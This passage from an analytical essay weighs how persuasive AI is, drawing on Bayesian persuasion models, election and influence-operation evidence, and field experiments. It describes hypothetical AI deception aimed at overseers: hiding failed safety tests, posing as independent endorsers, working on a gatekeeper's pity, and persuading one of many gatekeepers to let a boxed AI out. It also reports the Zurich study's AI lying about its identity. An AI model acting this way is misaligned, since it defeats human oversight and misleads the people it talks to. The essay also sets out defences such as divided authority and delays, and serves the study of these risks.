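Real people can switch to a wrong answer far more often than rational people would. In one of Jones and colleagues' chatbot experiments, participants at first thought the wrong answer had only a 5 percent chance of being right, on average. A rational person would switch to it only after coming to see it as at least 50 percent likely, so no more than 10 percent of participants should have switched. Among those who got no feedback on earlier questions, 38 to 48 percent did.

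Kamenica and Gentzkow's model assumes that the persuader cannot hide or distort the result of the investigation, which suggests that people lose their protection when a persuader can. Suppose a persuader secretly runs 100 safety tests on a dangerous AI and reports only the passes. Each test passes 95 percent of safe systems and 5 percent of dangerous ones. A gatekeeper who starts with a 1 percent belief that the AI is safe, and who sees two passes and thinks they were the only tests, should rationally raise that belief to 78 percent. If only two tests were run, a dangerous system would pass both only once in 400 tries. With 100 secret tests, the persuader has a 96 percent chance of getting at least two passes.

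A gatekeeper who knew about the other 98 tests would not be misled by this. The judge in the example can't be misled this way because the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. But a person talking to an AI that produces dozens of favourable facts usually does not know how many unfavourable ones it left out.

Mistaken beliefs about the world have a similar effect. Mythos 5's second account made it look as though an independent person had checked its code. Suppose a maintainer starts with a 1 percent chance that some unusual code is safe and treats each independent endorsement as multiplying the odds by ten. One endorsement raises the chance to 9 percent, and two raise it to 50. The maintainer calculates correctly but is wrong to count two endorsements from the same AI as independent evidence. Overconfidence is a similar mistake, and may explain much of what happened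 in Jones and colleagues' experiment, since participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

The limit also assumes the target's preferences stay the same. The judge's threshold is 50 percent because this judge considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If the prosecutor made the judge so afraid of crime that a 30 percent chance of guilt seemed enough, the judge would convict everyone without seeing any evidence. Linch calls this "non-epistemic" persuasion, since it works on preferences, emotions, identity or attention instead of beliefs. A gatekeeper might come to pity the AI and release it while still thinking it dangerous. Kamenica and Gentzkow also rule out payments, as Yudkowsky did in his games, but a real AI with access to money could offer them.

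A more intelligent persuader could make selected evidence harder to recognise and false identities more convincing, but how much this would help is unknown. The target also has defences that don't require matching the persuader's intelligence, such as asking how many tests there were or telephoning the person behind the second account.

### Where are the effects outside the laboratory?

AI beat champion debaters in 2026, but in conversations that people had agreed to have. If AI were as persuasive everywhere, the effects should be visible in elections and online propaganda. Tadepalli looked for them in November 2026 and found almost none.

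American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterm elections. About 90 percent of this was Republican money, and the Republicans lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the AI messages had worked, there would have been a late swing towards the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

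The election results are weak evidence. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a one-point effect. Polls would also have picked up any effect that built up over months, so it would not appear as a gap between the polls and the results. Most importantly, an advertisement made with AI, like any other, cannot answer objections, and answering them is what gives a conversation its advantage.

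A better test is a campaign that had chatbots hold conversations with voters by text message. Only 1.7 percent of the voters it contacted replied, and between 10 and 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 of every 100,000 contacted. However persuasive the chatbots were, they could influence few voters because so few replied.

Foreign propaganda has done no better, according to Tadepalli. In OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But these operations used models that are now old, and OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, so successful ones may be better hidden.

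Simon, who also thinks that attention is the main obstacle, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. A million dollars would therefore win over between 13,000 and 21,000 voters with a model, compared with 10,000 with traditional methods. This advantage is much smaller than one would expect from how cheaply a model can write.

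Attention is less of an obstacle for an assistant that people already use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

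| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The hidden persuasion had less than a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 0.034 effect is small enough to be due to chance. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation.

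This is the best evidence so far that ability in the laboratory doesn't automatically turn into influence. It tells us less about more dangerous persuaders, mainly because the chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, and most people probably don't talk to an assistant about economic policy very often. An AI that could steer the conversation, or that had become a person's confidant, might do better, though one that steered too obviously would lose the benefit of being hidden.

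Linch describes another live experiment with a very different result, a covert study in which researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o argue with people on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The AI's accounts did better than about 98 percent of human users. The same model had reached only about the 78th percentile when OpenAI paid raters to judge its written arguments. In the Zurich study, the AI lied about itself, for example by posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. Many people condemned the study as unethical, but Linch considers it more realistic for that reason, since a manipulative AI would not follow research ethics either. The AI also didn't have to win people's attention, because the forum's users had come to hear opposing arguments.

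The effects may be missing only because serious use has hardly begun. Hackenburg and colleagues, whom Clark quotes, consider it settled that AI can out-persuade humans, and think the open question is how, where and for whom people will use it. In experiments, AI has already influenced more than opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour.

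Linch draws a less alarming conclusion from AI's limited adoption. Businesses that depend on persuasion have adopted language models at about the usual rate for office work, and much more slowly than software companies have. If AI were better than professional persuaders at most of the job, sales and marketing firms would have a strong reason to adopt it faster. Linch therefore places AI's persuasive ability between that of the median person and the median professional in the real world, but between that of professionals and the best humans in experiments. Linch also now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated, a shift away from Altman's forecast.

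If use is only beginning, effects should grow as more campaigns and fraudsters adopt conversational AI, but if attention is the obstacle, even widespread use should have little effect on people who have no reason to listen. The text-message campaign and Kalla's experiment both favour the attention explanation for politics. Neither provides much evidence about fraud, where a swindler can contact a million people and needs only a few to reply.

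### An average, a chosen person and lasting control

The fear that a much smarter mind could control beliefs is often about a different kind of success from the one the evidence measures. Political experiments measure the average shift in a group. A small average shift can decide a close election, but the persuader has to reach enough people. In the text-message campaign, 1.7% of the voters contacted replied. If all of them had moved as far as the people in Kalla's open conversations, 21 percentage points, support among the voters contacted would have risen by only about a third of a percentage point.

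An AI in a box has a harder task because it has to persuade a particular person, and the average effect across many people is a poor guide to its chances. Even if a 13-point shift came from one person in eight changing their mind completely, the same persuader would usually fail with any one gatekeeper.

An AI persuader would do much better if any one of several people could release it. Suppose that each of 100 rational gatekeepers starts with a 1 percent belief that release is safe, would release the AI if that belief reached 50 percent, and sees different evidence. If release is dangerous, the AI has at most about a 1 percent chance of misleading each gatekeeper but up to a 64 percent chance of misleading at least one. If two particular people had to agree, and each judged separate evidence, the chance would fall to about one in 10,000. The way an organisation divides authority can therefore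 matter more than its members' intelligence or vigilance.

Controlling someone's beliefs for a long time is even harder. The effects of a single conversation fade, and the persuader has to succeed again each time the target hears another view. A persuader with a 90 percent chance of keeping someone convinced through each month would have a 28 percent chance of keeping them convinced for a year. Cults and abusive partners sometimes control people for years, but they usually isolate their victims and control much of their daily lives, which takes more than skill with words.

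However, an AI that wants to escape doesn't need lasting control. It only needs to persuade the gatekeeper for long enough to be let out, even if the gatekeeper regrets it an hour later. A brief success would do the most harm when the decision can't be reversed. A delay between the decision and its execution would give the gatekeeper time to reconsider.
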